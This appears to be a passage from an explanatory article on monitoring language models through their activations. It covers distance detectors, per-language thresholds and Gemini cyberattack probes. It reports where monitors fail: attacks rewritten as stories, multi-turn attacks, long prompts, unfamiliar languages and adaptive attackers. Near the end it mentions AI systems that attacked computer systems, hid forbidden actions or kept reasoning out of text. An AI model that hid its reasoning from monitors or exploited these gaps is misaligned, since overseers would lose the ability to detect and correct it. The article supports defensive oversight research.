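The distance detector flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations, although they were translations of familiar, harmless ones. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, false alarms fell to 7.6% and the monitor caught as many failures as before. But the benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the monitor catches harm in that language. The guard alone had no false alarms in Swahili, but that may be because it flags nothing in Swahili, harmful or not. The 20 examples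 may also have made harmful Swahili conversations look as familiar to the detector as harmless ones. Once a developer adds a language to the reference set, the guard has to detect harm in that language with little help from the distance detector.

Distance helped most when Feng and colleagues took the activation from the guard itself, at the last token. With the original Gemma model, or with activations pooled over all tokens, the published average was between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than the guard alone. They suggest that the last token works best because the guard is trained to give its verdict there. But a guard's activations can also lose distinctions that its training didn't require, which makes some unfamiliar inputs look familiar.

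### When distance ranks inputs backward

Distance can also give harmful inputs lower scores than harmless ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarised each input with nine numbers describing how its activations change from layer to layer, mainly in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. On a set of tweets, a classifier trained on these numbers with labelled examples separated hateful from ordinary tweets with an AUC of 0.644. Distance from ordinary tweets, computed from the same numbers, had an AUC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to get lower distance scores than ordinary ones.

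This can happen because a group's average squared distance depends on its spread as well as its centre:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre

Suppose ordinary tweets centre on the reference point, 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and hateful ones centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance from the reference is 4 for ordinary tweets and 1 + 1 = 2 for hateful ones. The hateful tweets are therefore closer to the reference on average, even though their centre is farther from it.

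Saghir found the same reversal with ironic tweets (0.435) and a weaker one with toxic comments on news sites (0.467). Distance ranked spam correctly (0.742), and none of ten earlier evaluations showed a clear reversal, so the problem affects only some kinds of input. A developer needs labelled examples to tell which ones.

A detector can look better than it is when the inputs it separates differ in length. Another score, based on how scattered an input's activations are and how they shift between layers, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUC of 0.919. Among messages of similar length, the AUC was only 0.530, so the score had mostly detected length.

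### Comparing an input with its translation

A paired check looks for displacement in a single input. The system translates the input into English, or restates it briefly, and computes a harm score for both versions. With s(x) as the score of the original and s(x′) as that of the new version, the gap is:

gap = s(x′) − s(x)

In the worked example, the score is the first coordinate, and the model refuses when the score is above 2. A perfect translation returns each input to its familiar position.

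| Case | Harmful input, before and after translation | Gap | Harmless input, before and after translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1.5 and 4 | 2.5 | −2.5 and 0 | 2.5 |
| Shrinkage | 1 and 4 | 3 | 0.2 and 0 | −0.2 |
| Rotation | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The translation's score identifies the harmful input in all three cases. The gap alone is not a reliable sign of harm, because an offset gives harmful and harmless inputs the same gap. A developer could use the translation's score to decide whether to block a request, and the gap to learn which kinds of input make the original score unreliable.

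Such checks are still closer to a proposal than an established method. In a related approach, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* scores an input by how much the result changes when the prompt is rephrased. The experiment with text rewritten by a reversible rule also indirectly supports such checks, because models gave far fewer harmful answers when they first wrote out the request in plain English.

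The check depends on the new version keeping the original's meaning, and translation is least reliable in the low-resource languages where the check would be most useful. A summary of a long document may omit the one harmful sentence. The document could also contain instructions for the summarizing model to leave something out. Each check requires at least one more run of a language model, so a developer might reserve it for inputs that a distance detector has flagged.

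### Separate thresholds for languages and lengths

A simpler approach is to keep one probe for harm but give each kind of input its own threshold. For each kind, such as Swahili prompts of under 1,000 tokens, the developer runs the probe on harmless examples and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. The system identifies the language and length of each new input and flags it if its score is above the matching threshold. This addresses the problem that thresholds set on English inputs fail in other languages.

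The method needs only harmless examples, which are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. But without harmful examples, the developer can't tell what share of harmful inputs the probe catches. In the worked example, the threshold that 1% of harmless inputs exceed is −2.03 in the offset case, 0.67 under shrinkage and 0.47 under rotation. At these thresholds, the probe catches practically all harmful inputs in the offset case, 95% under shrinkage and only 1% under rotation. Because the false-alarm rate is 1% in all three cases, the developer can't use it to detect that the probe has stopped working.

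A low false-alarm rate also takes more examples than the few dozen Aziz and colleagues used to calibrate their classifier. Among 64 harmless examples, fewer than one on average should exceed a correct 1% threshold, which is too few to locate it. With 1,000 examples, about ten should exceed it, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each combination of 30 languages, five length ranges, and the presence or absence of tools needs 300 thresholds and about 300,000 examples.

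### Probes for million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind faced the problem of input length when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompted classifier, which is a second language model instructed to classify each prompt, can also detect these requests, but it could double the cost of running the system. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

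The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long test prompts by putting short requests before, after or between large amounts of public code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2. If the same request is in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

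An attention probe averages across a prompt's tokens using learned weights. It missed 87.9% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues at one point blame this design for too many false alarms on long prompts, but it produced none in their results. Dilution better explains the misses, since the many other tokens in a long prompt can weaken the attack's effect on the average.

Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. Let yⱼ be the activation of token j after a small network has processed it, and let vₕ be one of several directions that the probe learns. The score is:

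score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Only the highest-scoring token counts for each direction, so extra code can't lower the score. But it can raise the score because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, as when a guardrail checks a long document in segments.

One MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a larger version flagged 82%. The researchers therefore preferred a compromise, the rolling attention probe, which computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. The averaging reduces the influence of any single unusual token.

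The researchers also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It produced about 2,500 designs, and the two they selected for comparison both used something like MultiMax.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
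|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, long training data added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
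| Gemini 2.5 Flash as prompted classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as a missed attack, so a probe can have an overall error of 2.64% while missing 42.5% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling probe outperformed all the language models, but its overall error of 2.50% was higher than that of either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

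The rolling probe missed only 3% of long attacks even though it was trained without any long examples, so the tokens of a harmful request must still produce recognisable activations among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The simpler probes failed mostly because of how they combined token scores, not because the harmful tokens' activations were displaced.

The researchers conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training required 22 times the resources. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of the attacks rewritten as stories, which were not in the training data. Each also missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included multi-turn conversations.

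They got the best results by pairing a probe with a prompted classifier. The pair uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

if probe score ≤ τ₁: allow the request

if τ₁ < probe score < τ₂: ask the prompted classifier

if probe score ≥ τ₂: flag the request

The rolling probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model. When it passed the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone. Such a pair could also have a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap considerably, so the savings are more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

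Google has since deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this work. Their study covers only what users send, not what the model writes, and they found no significant protection against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce:

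1,000 × 0.90 = 900 correct flags

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or 8%, are correct. If a person took two minutes to review each one, a day's flags would take 363 hours. Detecting every harmful request at the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. To make half the flags correct while detecting 90% of harmful requests, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%.

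A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a prompted classifier examines all 10,890 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, 810 correct flags and about 500 false alarms remain. Of the remaining flags, 62% are correct, and reviewing them takes 44 hours, though the system catches 81% of harmful requests instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the second check rarely makes the same mistakes as the first. If both misread Swahili, for example, many false alarms will remain.

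Unfamiliar inputs can account for a large share of false alarms. If 1% of the million daily requests are harmless and in Swahili, a detector that flags 98.4% of them produces 9,840 false alarms a day from Swahili alone, about as many as the original monitor produced from all traffic. At the 7.6% rate that Feng and colleagues reached by adding 20 examples, it would produce 760.

How a system responds to a flag should depend on how reliable the flag is. The system can log an unusual input or send it for a paired check with little effect on the user, but blocking every unusual input would in practice shut out speakers of some languages.

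### Monitors that drift too

The displacement that disables a model's refusals could also disable a monitor that reads the model's activations. Directions that represent factuality can reverse during a conversation, guardrails miss harm in long documents, and a guard model's final verdict on an agent can be wrong even when the guard's middle layers contain the right information. A probe trained on English chats could therefore fail on the inputs for which the developer needs it.

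A classifier that reads text instead of activations does not avoid the problem, because it is also a model with its own activations. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, as a prompted classifier, and it missed 55% of long attacks, far more than the rolling probe did. Two monitors with different weaknesses may still be safer than one.

The usual reply to the objection is to train monitors on varied data and recalibrate them for new kinds of input. Training on long inputs did repair the attention probe, but varied data does not reliably prepare a monitor for kinds of failure it has never seen. Feng and colleagues compared a single guard trained on six extra kinds of failure with six guards that each trained on one of them, and tested both on a seventh kind. When the seventh kind was scheming by an assistant, the single guard based on Gemma 2 2B caught 70.2% of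 the conversations, and the six guards based on the same model together caught 36.1%. When it was extreme flattery, the single guard caught 42.7% and the six guards caught 49.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the six guards, because a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it.

Recalibrating the threshold can't correct a rotation or a reversal, and the developer has to know that a new kind of input exists before collecting examples of it. Distance detectors can help because they measure displacement, so they may flag an input as unfamiliar even when a harm probe misclassifies it. The developer can then have people label some of these inputs and use them to retrain the probe. The developer must also recompute the means, covariances and thresholds after every update to the model, since weight drift changes the activations of familiar inputs too.

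### Why Anthropic is giving activation monitoring priority

Developers currently watch for misbehaviour largely by reading what models write, including their reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become less reliable because, as models improve, more of their reasoning takes place in activations without appearing in text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

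The December 3, 2026 update also mentions incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, and its written output may not show this. The team has therefore shifted from a long-term effort to understand models completely towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes.

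Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's summary of its experience, not a test of whether activation distance predicts where training will fail. Some of Anthropic's experiments had better results. In one, advice on ethical dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour as an agent. But if narrow effects are common, a deployed model will meet many inputs on which alignment training barely changed its behaviour, and monitors will have to catch more of the resulting failures.

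Monitoring a model for its own misbehaviour is harder than monitoring users for harmful requests. For its probes, Google DeepMind had prompts that security experts had labelled as attacks or legitimate questions. There is no such obvious source of labels for misbehaviour that a model keeps out of its text. Developers can train a probe on examples of a model deceiving on instruction, but as with other lie detectors, they would then be using it on a different kind of input from the one it was trained on.
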